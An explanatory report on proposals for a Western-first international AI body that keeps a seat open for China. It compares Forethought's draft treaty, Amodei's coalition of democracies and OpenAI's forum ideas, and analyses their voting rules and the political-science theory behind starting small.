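# Founding an international AI body without China while keeping a seat open for it

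## What does it mean to found an AI body without China and keep a seat open?

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) mostly at home, but since 2023 companies, politicians and researchers have proposed international bodies to do some of this work. A common model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and inspects nuclear sites. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), three cofounders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed an IAEA for superintelligence in spring 2023, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon supported it. Others preferred the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change or the International Civil Aviation Organization as a model. Under any of these models, someone has to decide which states write the rules.

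One way to set up an international AI body is for the United States and allied states to negotiate the rules and begin work without China, while setting out a path for it to join later on stated terms. The founders form a Western-first coalition, and the path to membership is an open seat. "Western" is used loosely, since the founders usually include Japan and South Korea. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, sketches a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all economically useful work. Its founders are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, and China is invited to join afterwards.

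Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, outlined the idea in June 2026. A coalition would begin with "ideologically aligned democracies" and later admit less aligned countries that accept its standards in return for the benefits of membership. "Ideally, the entire world would eventually join," he wrote.

The design is still a proposal, and the current US government is unenthusiastic about any global AI rules. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Donald Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while China's President Xi Jinping urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

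### Four membership designs

| Design | Who writes the rules | China's way in |
|---|---|---|
| Universal body | All states that wish to take part | Present from the start |
| Joint founding | The United States and China | Founder |
| Closed alliance | The United States and its allies | None |
| Western-first coalition with an open seat | The United States and its allies | Later entry on set terms |

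The United Nations is the clearest example of a universal body. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UN convened all 193 member states in Geneva in July 2026 for the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. No state needs an invitation to a forum like this. Forethought compared a UN-led AGI project with one led by democracies. It judged the UN version more legitimate and more likely to include China, but also less feasible, more exposed to stalemate in the Security Council, and more dependent on concessions to authoritarian governments.

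*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out a draft agreement in which the United States and China found the body together. They would be the first members of its Executive Council and could add other states that have power over AI development. This reverses the open-seat arrangement, since China would be a founder and America's allies would wait to be admitted. Scher and colleagues chose this order because they think any agreement on AI depends on those two countries. The two governments have moved only a short way in this direction. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

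An American-led AI body could be founded with or without China. In May 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, suggested that the United States use its lead in AI to build a global mechanism that countries "including China" could take part in. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) compared the proposed body to the IAEA, of which China is a member.

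A closed alliance does not aim to bring in the countries it leaves out. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) sorts AI frameworks by whether outsiders may join, and classes the AI Partnership for Defence, a US-led military forum, as closed. A newer grouping is closed to China because of its purpose. In November 2026 the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026).

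A body that is open on paper may be closed in practice, so an open seat can differ little from a closed alliance. Natorski found that new AI frameworks often start with a few like-minded countries, which then bring in others. The Global Partnership on AI, for example, began in 2020 with 14 states and the European Union and grew to 29 members, and Natorski counts it as open. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026), a study of a new body that China is founding, classifies the same partnership as "values-gated" because its members commit to human rights and shared democratic values. Both labels fit, but what matters for China is the content of the entry terms. To meet a term about testing models, China would have to change what its AI companies do, but to meet one about democracy, it would have to change its form of government.

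An open seat is also more than a plan to negotiate with China later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that companies in democratic countries first coordinate on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Those governments could coordinate without either side admitting the other to an organization.

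### What the body would do

Proposals differ as much over what an AI body should do as over who should belong to it. Natorski cites a survey of 47 proposed institutions whose functions range from building scientific consensus to responding to emergencies. Four functions matter most here, and China's absence affects each differently.

The lightest role is setting standards for testing. Governments would agree on how to check for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expected government testing institutes to develop such standards together, and expected companies to welcome them because one set of tests is cheaper than a dozen. A partial membership still gets most of that benefit. Chinese models would not face the shared tests unless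 Chinese developers or regulators chose to adopt them, which they could do without China joining. The OECD, a club of mostly rich economies, already has nine non-members that adhere to its AI recommendation, including Brazil and Argentina.

Licensing is more demanding. A developer would need permission before a training run, the long computation that produces a model, if the run exceeded a compute threshold, measured in operations (FLOP). In 2024 Belfield described 10^26 FLOP as the emerging threshold for extra scrutiny, and Forethought's draft treaty sets the licensing threshold at 10^27. China's absence would seriously weaken licensing, because developers in member states would wait for approval while Chinese developers carried on. Belfield worried about states undercutting one another in this way, and about "compute havens", countries that would offer computing power free of the rules.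 The suggested remedy is to withhold advanced chips from these countries. That could work quickly against a small country with no chip industry, but it would be slower and less certain against China, which already has large data centres and developers of its own.

A body could also share access to chips, to models or to the income they bring, and excluding non-members is part of how such a body would work. Members of Amodei's coalition would share chips and chip-making machines freely with one another and deny them to adversaries, to make joining more attractive and staying out a greater disadvantage. Members can share without China, but its exclusion gives it a stronger reason to build its own supply.

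Finally, member states could pool money, chips and staff to build advanced AI jointly. Belfield considers a project shared by the United States and China "neither feasible nor desirable", since frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) has military uses and the risk of espionage is very high. The founders would leave China out on purpose, but its absence is more dangerous here than in any other function. Belfield argues that a rival that cannot win the race can accept American dominance, seek an agreement, or threaten coercion, from cyberattacks to strikes on facilities. Forethought also lists racing and conflict among the drawbacks of a project without China. Belfield thinks an allied project would frighten a rival less than a purely American one, because many governments and companies would find it hard to plan a surprise attack in secret.

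The value of an open seat depends on the kind of body. In a standards body, China would gain a say over test procedures. In a joint project, it might gain a share in the most powerful technology its rivals have, so the founders would have far more reason to hesitate about admitting China.

### Founders, applicants and outsiders

A founding member negotiates the original rules and often keeps lasting privileges under them. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia and Brazil, signed the agreement on China's World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) as founding members in July 2026, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Forethought's proposal explicitly gives founders a privilege by requiring major decisions to have the agreement of two thirds of the founding members as well as two thirds of the votes. A state that joins later can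 buy votes but can never be counted as a founding member.

Accession means joining after the founding, usually by negotiating with the existing members, the incumbents. China joined the World Trade Organization this way in 2001, after fifteen years of talks, on specific terms set out in an accession protocol. It also joined Intelsat after its founding, the satellite network that Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* presents as a precedent for AI. An American company managed Intelsat for its first fifteen years, and members' votes depended on their use of the system. China is on the member list of ITSO (2018), the intergovernmental organisation that remains after Intelsat's privatisation.

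Observers attend without being full members. The United States was an observer when the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, drafted its convention on AI. It still had considerable influence. By Natorski's account, the states held the most sensitive talks behind closed doors because the United States asked them to. Some bodies have further grades of membership. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, from the US think tank IAPS, discusses core, affiliate and observer members for a network of government testing bodies. China could be an affiliate or observer for years before anyone voted on its full membership, or instead of such a vote.

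The voting rule determines how many existing members it takes to keep an applicant out. Under a consensus rule, a decision passes only if no member objects. NATO admits members by consensus, and Turkey and Hungary held up Sweden's entry until early 2024 after all the other allies had approved it. A supermajority rule requires more than half the votes, often two thirds, so no single member has a veto. Forethought's draft treaty would require two thirds of the votes to exclude a state that is willing to invest and follow the rules, so the opponents of entry would have to find the majority.

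A state's outside option is what it can get by staying out. China's includes WAICO, which had 38 founding members by November 2026. China was the first of them to approve the agreement, and the organisation was still preparing to become fully operational, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Guey and colleagues describe a proposed design that is open to any sovereign state, sets no test of values and focuses on development. WAICO gives China partners and a role in writing rules, but it cannot supply the advanced chips that American export controls block, so it replaces only part of what a Western-first coalition might offer.

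Other countries have outside options too, and Washington has considered discouraging them. The State Department drafted a letter warning the signatories of a US-led AI statement against "duplicative initiatives", according to The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. The draft did not name China or WAICO, and it had not been sent when the article was published.

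### Why China is the hard case

China has its own frontier developers. In early 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that one Chinese company could make frontier or near-frontier models. China is also the main target of export controls, the government limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making machines abroad. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the controls were still in dispute when Trump and Xi met there, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed new American curbs on AI chips among the threats to the détente.

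Whether the seat would ever be filled depends on three separate things.

China would have to want the seat. Its leaders would compare joining under rules written by others with what they could get by staying out, partly by considering how China would rank against other countries in each case. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026) argues that China will not accept an agreement to slow AI development if the deal leaves it permanently in second place.

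The founders would have to admit China, perhaps years after making the promise and under different governments. IAPS notes that the United States and its allies might be reluctant to include the Chinese government even in a testing network, despite China's importance to frontier AI.

The terms would also have to be ones that China can meet and the members can check. Amodei says that verifying compliance is a serious difficulty in any agreement with authoritarian governments. But his coalition would also require its members to reject AI-powered repression, and a Chinese government could fail that condition even if it passed every technical inspection.

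If any one of these conditions fails, the seat stays empty, and outsiders may find it hard to tell which one failed. Founders who expect China never to apply can promise it a seat while giving up almost nothing.

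## Who has proposed this, and on what terms would China enter?

Most proposals for a US-led AI body come from researchers and from executives of American AI companies. The proposals differ on who else would found the body, what members would have to accept, and whether China could join. Only Forethought has written its terms into a draft treaty.

### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

The plan dates from January 2026 and is named after the satellite organisation that China joined after its founding. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) centres on giving countries other than the United States real influence over a small number of decisions while Washington runs the project from day to day. The author describes the plan as more of a work in progress than Forethought's usual publications and does not currently intend to continue the research. The author thinks many of the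 details are probably wrong but that a concrete plan could be useful if political opinion changed suddenly and leaders wanted to act fast.

A small group of democracies would first form a coalition without the United States, which would strengthen their bargaining position, and then make a deal with the United States. Of the nine founders, the five English-speaking countries already share sensitive intelligence, and the other four are essential to the supply of advanced chips. The author concedes that the group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people. China is not among the founders because the author presumes the United States would not accept it as one.

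Taiwan is not a founder either, although its chipmaker TSMC is central to the industry. The author left Taiwan out to make Chinese membership more likely. The draft treaty invites China, the European Union and "Chinese Taipei", the name under which Taiwan competes at the Olympics, to join as non-founding members. No other proposal described here makes a concession to China on Taiwan.

To join, a government would buy equity in the project and agree to follow its rules. China would have to stop its developers from training any model with more than 10^27 FLOP unless the project approved, and the United States would hold about half the project's votes or more. China would also have to let the project check that any such model was not gaining the ability to automate much of AI research. It would not have to become a democracy or meet a human rights standard.

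In return, members would get a share of the profits in proportion to their investment, a say in decisions, and the right to buy frontier chips. The chips are probably China's strongest incentive to join, given American export controls.

States that stayed out could still receive some benefits if they were "in good standing". A state would qualify if it had verifiably made no attempt to train a model above the threshold without permission and had not carried out cyberattacks or other aggression against members. It would then receive some of the profits and could buy access to the project's models and trade in AI products. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. States not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade, and the author names China and Russia as countries that chip suppliers might have to refuse.

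Even to stay outside in good standing, China would therefore have to accept the limit on training, which is the main burden of membership. Joining would give it chips, votes and a larger share of the profits. The condition on cyberattacks could also cause trouble, because the United States and its allies have often accused China of hacking. Members would settle a dispute over that condition by a two-thirds vote.

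The founders would keep some powers however much equity China bought. The project's data centres would all be on founders' territory, half of them in the United States, and the leaders of every founding state would have access to switches that could shut them down. If the technology allowed it, the project would also encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. The author designed these measures to stop the United States from seizing the project, but they would also leave China dependent on data centres that other governments could shut down.

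### How much would China's vote count?

Votes in Intelsat for AGI depend on equity. The United States would hold 52%, and the eight other founders would together hold 15%, an average of about 1.9% each. Later entrants could buy another 23% in stages. Forethought reserves the last 10% for countries in good standing, with half divided equally and half divided by population. China has about 17% of the world's people, so it would receive a little under 1% from this reserve if every country qualified, and would have to buy the rest of its stake.

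Most decisions need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. Major decisions need two thirds. These include choosing the company that builds AGI, setting limits on the values the AGI is trained to follow, deploying a model, enforcing the rules and amending the treaty.

If all equity carries votes, the founders hold 67%, just over the two thirds they need. As long as they agree, later entrants cannot block them, even if China buys the whole 23% and every country in good standing votes with it. But if one average founder dissents, the rest have 65.1%. They then need about 1.5 percentage points from later entrants, which China could supply or withhold. In a dispute between the United States and one of its allies, China might decide the outcome. That would make the seat more valuable to Beijing and could make Washington more reluctant to offer it.

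The voting shares would change if companies bought the equity, because companies would share in the profits but have no votes. If they bought the whole 23%, only the other 77% would count, and the American share of the votes would rise to 67.5%, enough for the United States to pass major decisions alone. It would lose that power once governments bought more than one of the 23 percentage points, so even a small Chinese purchase could end it.

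The reserved 10% might not carry votes either, since the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only. If it carried none and governments bought the whole 23%, the founders would hold 74.4% of the votes. Later entrants could then decide the result only if at least four founders with average shares dissented.

| Who votes | United States | Eight other founders | Everyone else | Could the US pass a major decision alone? |
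|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equity | 52.0% | 15.0% | 33.0% | No |
| Companies buy the 23%, the reserve votes | 67.5% | 19.5% | 13.0% | Yes |
| Governments buy the 23%, the reserve does not vote | 57.8% | 16.7% | 25.6% | No |
| Companies buy the 23%, the reserve does not vote | 77.6% | 22.4% | 0% | Yes |

These figures follow the draft treaty. The separate requirement for agreement from two thirds of the founders (six of nine) appears only in Forethought's summary of the plan. If that requirement applied, the United States would always need five other founders for a major decision, and Chinese support could not replace any of them.

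Refusing a willing applicant is also a major decision, but this gives China limited protection, especially at the start. If unsold equity carries no votes, the United States would begin with at least 67.5% of the votes and could refuse China on its own under the draft treaty. Once other governments had bought all the available equity, and if the reserve also voted, a refusal would need support from every founder or from some newer members. China would have a better chance if it applied after other countries had joined, although they might have bought much of the equity by then.

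The treaty is also temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of the development of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. China could use those talks to ask for better terms, but by then the project would have built the technology and the founders might need China less.

### Amodei's coalition of democracies

The coalition that Dario Amodei proposed in June 2026 has much stricter entry terms and much less institutional detail. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* names no founding states and sets out no voting rule or procedure for applicants. Members would coordinate their rules on AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. They would also share AI's economic benefits with one another, for example by aligning the approval of new medicines, and help one another deal with job losses.

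Every member would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those Amodei recommends for the United States. Courts and senior human overseers would have to hold the users of autonomous weapons accountable. Governments could not use fully autonomous weapons against their own populations or buy personal data in bulk from companies for domestic surveillance. Anyone facing legal action by the state would have a right to advice from AI at least as capable as the government's.

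China is far from meeting these terms. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) cites reports that China has rebuilt its surveillance network around AI and given local police tools for "predictive policing". To meet them, the Communist Party would have to give up some of its methods of control at home and let courts restrain the state in ways they do not today.

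The main incentive to join is free trade in chips among members, and Amodei wants the United States and its allies to tighten their export controls at the same time. But China would also be applying to join a military partnership formed partly to defend its members against China. Members would share intelligence and jointly produce AI-enabled drones and cyber defences.

Amodei expects the coalition to be useful even if some countries never join, because it would put democracies in the best position to "contain and outcompete" repressive governments. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that universal membership is only a long-term hope in this plan, and that in practice a closed group of states would govern AI. The objection is partly unfair, since Amodei wants the coalition to grow and gives conditions for entry. But he does not say who would judge whether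 an applicant had met them, or whether meeting them would give a country the right to join. His essay also does not name China as a future member, and mentions it as a target of export controls.

Amodei's later essays treat China as a government to negotiate with. Under the September plan, as Shultz quotes it, any slowdown in AI development by American companies should be "limited by the lead" they hold over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. To protect that lead, Amodei would block sales of advanced chips and chip-making machines to China and act against unauthorised distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. In a CBS News interview soon afterwards, according to Shultz, Amodei thought the two countries could probably agree to ban the use of AI in making biological weapons, but that they would not go much further.

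The size of the lead matters a great deal in this plan but is hard to measure. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but points out that a country can have the best models and still trail in robotics, manufacturing or the use of AI across its economy. Unless the two sides agreed on a measure, China could not know how much American restraint it would get in return for its own.

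In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restated the plan's final step as coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Amodei also praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China to report AI incidents. China would cooperate on safety but still could not buy the chips, which would go only to coalition members under the June plan. The two plans are compatible, but together they offer China little unless it accepts the terms on repression.

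Anthropic takes a similar position in a paper on how the US-China contest might look in 2028, arguing that democracies must lead in AI and can shape the rules and norms that govern it.

### OpenAI's proposals and the G7 lunch at Evian

OpenAI has proposed an American-led body several times, describing its membership differently each time. In July 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios (2024) that a "U.S.-led global coalition" should make sure a democratic vision of AI prevailed over an authoritarian one. In this account, China was the coalition's rival.

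By May 2026, OpenAI was willing to include China in a worldwide AI body. OpenAI's Chris Lehane suggested the body hours before Trump met Xi in Beijing. He said it could be built by connecting the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, with the safety institutes that other countries were creating. OpenAI had already raised this idea in Washington. Claims Journal noted that White House officials had previously indicated they would reject worldwide governance of AI.

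Lehane named China but gave hardly any terms for its entry. He did not say whether China would help write the rules or join once they were finished, what it would have to accept, or what it would lose by staying away.

Five weeks later, AI executives discussed a similar body with heads of government over lunch at the G7 summit in Evian, France. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind attended, along with Trump and the leaders of France, Germany, the United Kingdom and Canada. According to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026), Altman was the first executive to speak and raised the idea of an international forum. Lehane told reporters afterwards that companies and governments had come together around a forum for "the different democratic countries" to work on standards. He hoped the standards would help countries keep their access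 to frontier models.

Access was urgent for America's allies because, days before the lunch, the Trump administration had cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models over security concerns. The incentive to join OpenAI's forum was therefore aimed at friendly governments as much as at rivals. Countries without their own frontier developer would have a strong reason to join. China has such developers, so losing access to American models would put less pressure on it.

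Amodei and Hassabis also called for a US-led coalition at the lunch, according to anonymous accounts that CNBC gathered and The Next Web relayed in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026). One source said Amodei wanted members to cooperate on access to frontier models and on a chip trade that excluded China. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) quotes Hassabis as asking for a "U.S.-led standards body" working closely with "the international democratic community".

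Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition, according to The Next Web's sources. An OpenAI official told Semafor that Carney had also compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which Carney once chaired. The G20 created that board, and China belongs to the G20, so a body built the same way would include China. But the comparison is second-hand, and Carney may have been thinking only of the board's work on common standards.

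The guests at Evian were more varied than Lehane's phrase suggests. The leaders of Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea also took part, and Egypt is an authoritarian state. If Egypt could join a forum for democratic countries, "democratic" would be a loose condition that the founders could apply strictly to China and leniently to their friends. The lunch produced no binding commitments.

Altman described the forum more fully in the *Financial Times* at the start of July. It would set standards, assess AI's capabilities and risks, help restrain companies from racing unsafely, and make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), his model was the IAEA, which was founded while the United States and the Soviet Union were expanding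 their nuclear arsenals. A rival that followed the rules could presumably join Altman's forum too. SiliconANGLE adds that inspectors would find AI training much harder to check than aircraft or nuclear plants, so it might be difficult to tell whether a participant was following the rules.

Two weeks later the company again stressed democracy in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), which quoted Altman's proposal with approval and described a global approach "built on democratic values". The United States would first settle a national standard, drawing on laws in California, New York and Illinois, and then extend it abroad. Those laws require companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois also requires independent checks. Lehane did not mention China or say whether democratic values would be a condition of entry.

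OpenAI's proposals also have weak penalties. A country that stayed out of Altman's forum would lose access to the technology, but Altman did not threaten wider trade restrictions. Brookings wants the G7 to accept the companies' offer only if the resulting standards are enforceable. It cites the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that combats money laundering, whose blacklist can cut countries off from financial markets. A similar blacklist for AI would penalize China more for staying out and bring the voluntary forum closer to Forethought's plan.

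Hassabis published a separate proposal in July. In a later post, he called it an "industry-wide standards body for frontier AI" (quoted in Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). That description centres on companies and leaves open what role foreign governments would have.

### Dealing with China without offering it membership

Some researchers would negotiate with China directly. Salib and Simon Goldstein propose that the United States threaten to throttle trade to win a mutual agreement on the pace of AI development. As in Forethought's plan, economic pressure would bring China to accept limits, but China would not have to join an organisation that others had designed. The think tank IFP recommends that Washington use its existing AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying them. Meanwhile,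 countries with national AI institutes would work together on similar guidelines and on verification technology.

Every proposal here depends on Washington. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported the president's refusal at the start of October, days after the summit that produced the hotline. Trump also announced a voluntary accord that the leaders of six major American technology companies had signed.

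### Which proposals contain a seat?

In the table below, a seat is explicit if the proposal names China as a possible member, and implied if China could qualify under general conditions. Only Forethought combines an explicit seat with detailed terms.

| Proposal | Founders | What China would have to accept | What it would gain | Cost of staying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Explicit seat** | | | | |
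| Forethought, January 2026 | United States and eight allies | Buy equity; seek approval for training above 10^27 FLOP | Chips, profits, votes | Loss of AI-related trade, unless in good standing |
| OpenAI (Lehane), May 2026 | Led by the United States; others unnamed | Not stated | A part in global rules | Not stated |
| **Implied seat** | | | | |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Aligned democracies | Common standards; rejection of AI-powered repression | Chips, shared economic benefits, mutual defence | No chips or chip-making machines |
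| OpenAI (Altman), July 2026 | Led by the United States; others unnamed | Take part and follow the rules | Access to the technology | No access through the forum |
| **No seat** | | | | |
| Forum as Lehane described it at Evian, June 2026 | Democratic countries | No entry terms for China | Nothing offered to China | Less secure access to frontier models |
| Amodei, September and November 2026 | No new body | Coordination on safety, with verification | Lower risk from AI; no chips | Export controls continue either way |
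| Salib and Goldstein, October 2026 | No new body | A mutual agreement on pace | American restraint in return | Throttled trade |

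## Why start without China instead of with it?

Forethought and Amodei both want democracies to settle the rules before China can join. They assume that the order in which states join affects the rules. The main theoretical argument for this comes from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998). In their model, a body that starts with the states that want the strictest rules and admits others later ends up with deeper cooperation (rules that require more of its members) than a body that all the states found together.

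### How a small start can protect strict rules

Every state in the model has a preferred level of strictness, and the members vote on a single level that binds them all. Each member votes for whichever option is closer to its preference. Under simple majority voting, the group therefore settles on the level its median member prefers, with as many members wanting a stricter level as a more lenient one.

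Suppose seven states are deciding how thoroughly developers must test AI models before release, on a scale from 0 (no tests) to 10. They prefer 9, 8, 7, 4, 3, 3 and 2. If all seven start the body together, they settle on 4, because three states want more and three want less. If the three strictest states start it alone, they settle on 8.

The other four then join one at a time, starting with the most willing. The existing standard stays in place unless enough members vote for a different whole number.

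| Members' preferences | Standard under simple majority | Standard under a two-thirds rule |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 8, 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 9, 8, 7, 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 9, 8, 7, 4, 3 | 7 | 8 |
| 9, 8, 7, 4, 3, 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 9, 8, 7, 4, 3, 3, 2 | 4 | 7 |

With simple majority voting, the founders' standard does not last. Once the fifth member joins, three of the five members vote to cut it to 7. Once the seventh joins, the lenient states have four of the seven votes and the standard falls to 4, so the founders have only delayed the result they would have got if everyone had joined at the start. If they foresaw this, they would have a reason to stop admitting members, whatever they had promised.

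A two-thirds rule preserves most of the early standard. Once the sixth member joins, the body can cut the standard from 8 to 7, but with all seven states inside, a further cut would need five votes and only four states want one. There are not enough votes among the seven to raise or lower any standard from 3 to 7. The body keeps whichever of these it already has, so it matters a great deal which states joined first. A three-quarters rule would have kept the standard at 8.

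Gilligan (2004) says in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* that Downs and colleagues assumed a two-thirds rule. Their model also supports the advice to admit states only as they become more willing to accept strict rules. A change in a state's preference can protect the standard as well as a voting rule can. If the state that began at 4 had moved to 7 before the last state joined, a simple majority of all seven would have chosen 7.

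Later research somewhat supports starting small. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that large founding groups have more varied preferences, which discourages deep cooperation, and they expect this problem to disappear in follow-up agreements. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* presents a model in which a climate coalition can start small and still grow large. But *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a paper on the World Trade Organization and its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), raises the possibility that a body becomes less effective as it gains members. The simple-majority column in the table shows one way this could happen.

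### Do all members need the same rules?

Gilligan argues, in reply to Downs and colleagues, that the conflict between breadth and depth arises from holding every state to the same rule. If a reluctant state can accept a looser limit than the others, its entry gives them no reason to loosen their own.

In Gilligan's model, each state *i* chooses how much to pollute, *x*ᵢ. Ideally, it would pollute at its own preferred level, *z*ᵢ, while the other states polluted nothing. Its loss is (*x*ᵢ − *z*ᵢ)² plus the squares of all the other states' pollution. One state proposes a treaty with a separate limit for each signatory, and the treaty takes effect only if every invited state accepts. The proposer offers the others just enough to make them sign and comply.

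In Gilligan's numerical example, four states would ideally pollute at level 1 and a reluctant fifth state at level 2.

| Who signs | Proposer's pollution | Each of the three other willing states | Reluctant state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| The four willing states | 0.47 | 0.33 | 2.00 | 3.47 |
| All five | 0.51 | 0.11 | 1.34 | 2.18 |

Leaving out the reluctant state gives the treaty fewer members and smaller cuts. When that state cuts its pollution from 2 to 1.34, the others benefit so much that they are willing to make larger cuts in exchange, except for the proposer, which cuts slightly less.

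Gilligan finds the same pattern in real treaties. The GATT began in 1947 with 23 members, and its early members included India, then one of the world's most protectionist countries. When the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals took effect in 1989, its members accounted for 82% of the world's chlorofluorocarbon consumption, and it left them at different levels of consumption. The European currency is the exception because it needed a single monetary policy, and governments did discuss letting a core group go first.

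Shared tests for AI are like a currency in that their value comes from being the same everywhere, so the argument for starting small applies to them. Limits on training could vary by country, as limits on chemicals did. But the states in Gilligan's model do not care who is ahead, whereas the United States and China do. Washington would see a looser training limit for China as a head start, and Beijing would find a stricter one just as hard to accept.

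Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) argue in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* that the supposed dilemma between deep obligations and wide participation is too simple, because depth has several dimensions. China might, for example, agree to report serious incidents long before it agreed to inspections.

Gilligan's result is also hard to apply to a coalition that does not wait for China. The reluctant state in the example is better off outside the treaty, where its loss is 0.55 instead of 0.74. It signs only because its refusal would leave everyone without a treaty for another round of bargaining. Gilligan admits that this unanimity requirement is a limitation, since real treaties rarely need every relevant state. A Western-first coalition would deliberately give up this pressure. China could benefit from more careful American AI development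 without limiting its own, unless the founders found another way to make China worse off for staying out.

### Changing what outsiders can fall back on

Founders may be able to put outsiders at such a disadvantage simply by going ahead. In *Ruling the world*, Gruber (2000) developed the idea of "go-it-alone power", the ability of some states to create an institution without others and thereby remove the situation those others preferred. An outsider might value the old situation at 10, joining at 6, and staying outside at 4. It would then join voluntarily but still be worse off than before the body existed.

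Gruber's main example is the European Monetary System, which linked European currencies. *Interstate Cooperation and the Hidden Face of Power* (1999) argues that Italy and the United Kingdom joined only because France and Germany could set it up without them. Italy and the United Kingdom would have preferred the earlier floating exchange rates, but these were no longer a realistic choice once their neighbours had gone ahead. *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon* extends the argument to developing countries that joined trade agreements such as NAFTA, and suggests that many of them mainly wanted to avoid being left behind.

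In AI, the founders' leverage over China comes mostly from chips. Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would let countries import advanced chips only if they accepted international safeguards on frontier training. Belfield argues that this would be less hostile to China than the present export controls, which offer it no way to regain access. Under the agreement, China could regain access by letting others verify its compliance.

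The existing controls also weaken the comparison with Italy and Britain. China has already lost the old status quo, so founding a new body would take away less than Gruber's theory requires. The founders would have to offer to restore access to chips, or threaten further measures such as wider trade restrictions. Their leverage also depends on chips remaining the main constraint on AI. Belfield accepted in 2024 that the plan would be much less compelling if better algorithms or distributing training across many sites reduced the need for large data centres.

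Gruber's theory also has to explain why an outsider would join the body instead of organising against it. Rosecrance, reviewing the book in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, praised Gruber's insights into why states join institutions even when the balance of power suggests they should not, but disagreed with his explanation of why states now balance against one another less. This gap is serious for AI because China is better able to build a counterweight to an American coalition than Italy was to build one to France and Germany.

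### Speed, trust and alarm

A few governments that already cooperate should reach an agreement sooner than a large and divided group. Forethought's main argument for a US-led project is also that it is more feasible. A chip agreement could begin with especially few members because, as Belfield points out, many steps in the supply chain depend on one to three companies, all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea. By comparison, each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

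Speed is a good reason to start with a small group, but that group could be just the United States and China rather than a set of allies. Allies might not be quick either. Belfield ranks a joint allied project as less feasible than either a private project or a purely American one, and expects the proposed institutions to take years or decades to build.

Trust is a better reason to begin with allies, at least for a body that would handle secrets. The United States already shares military intelligence with NATO and more sensitive material with its English-speaking allies in the Five Eyes. Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, also want Washington to work with allies to secure a democratic advantage in frontier AI.

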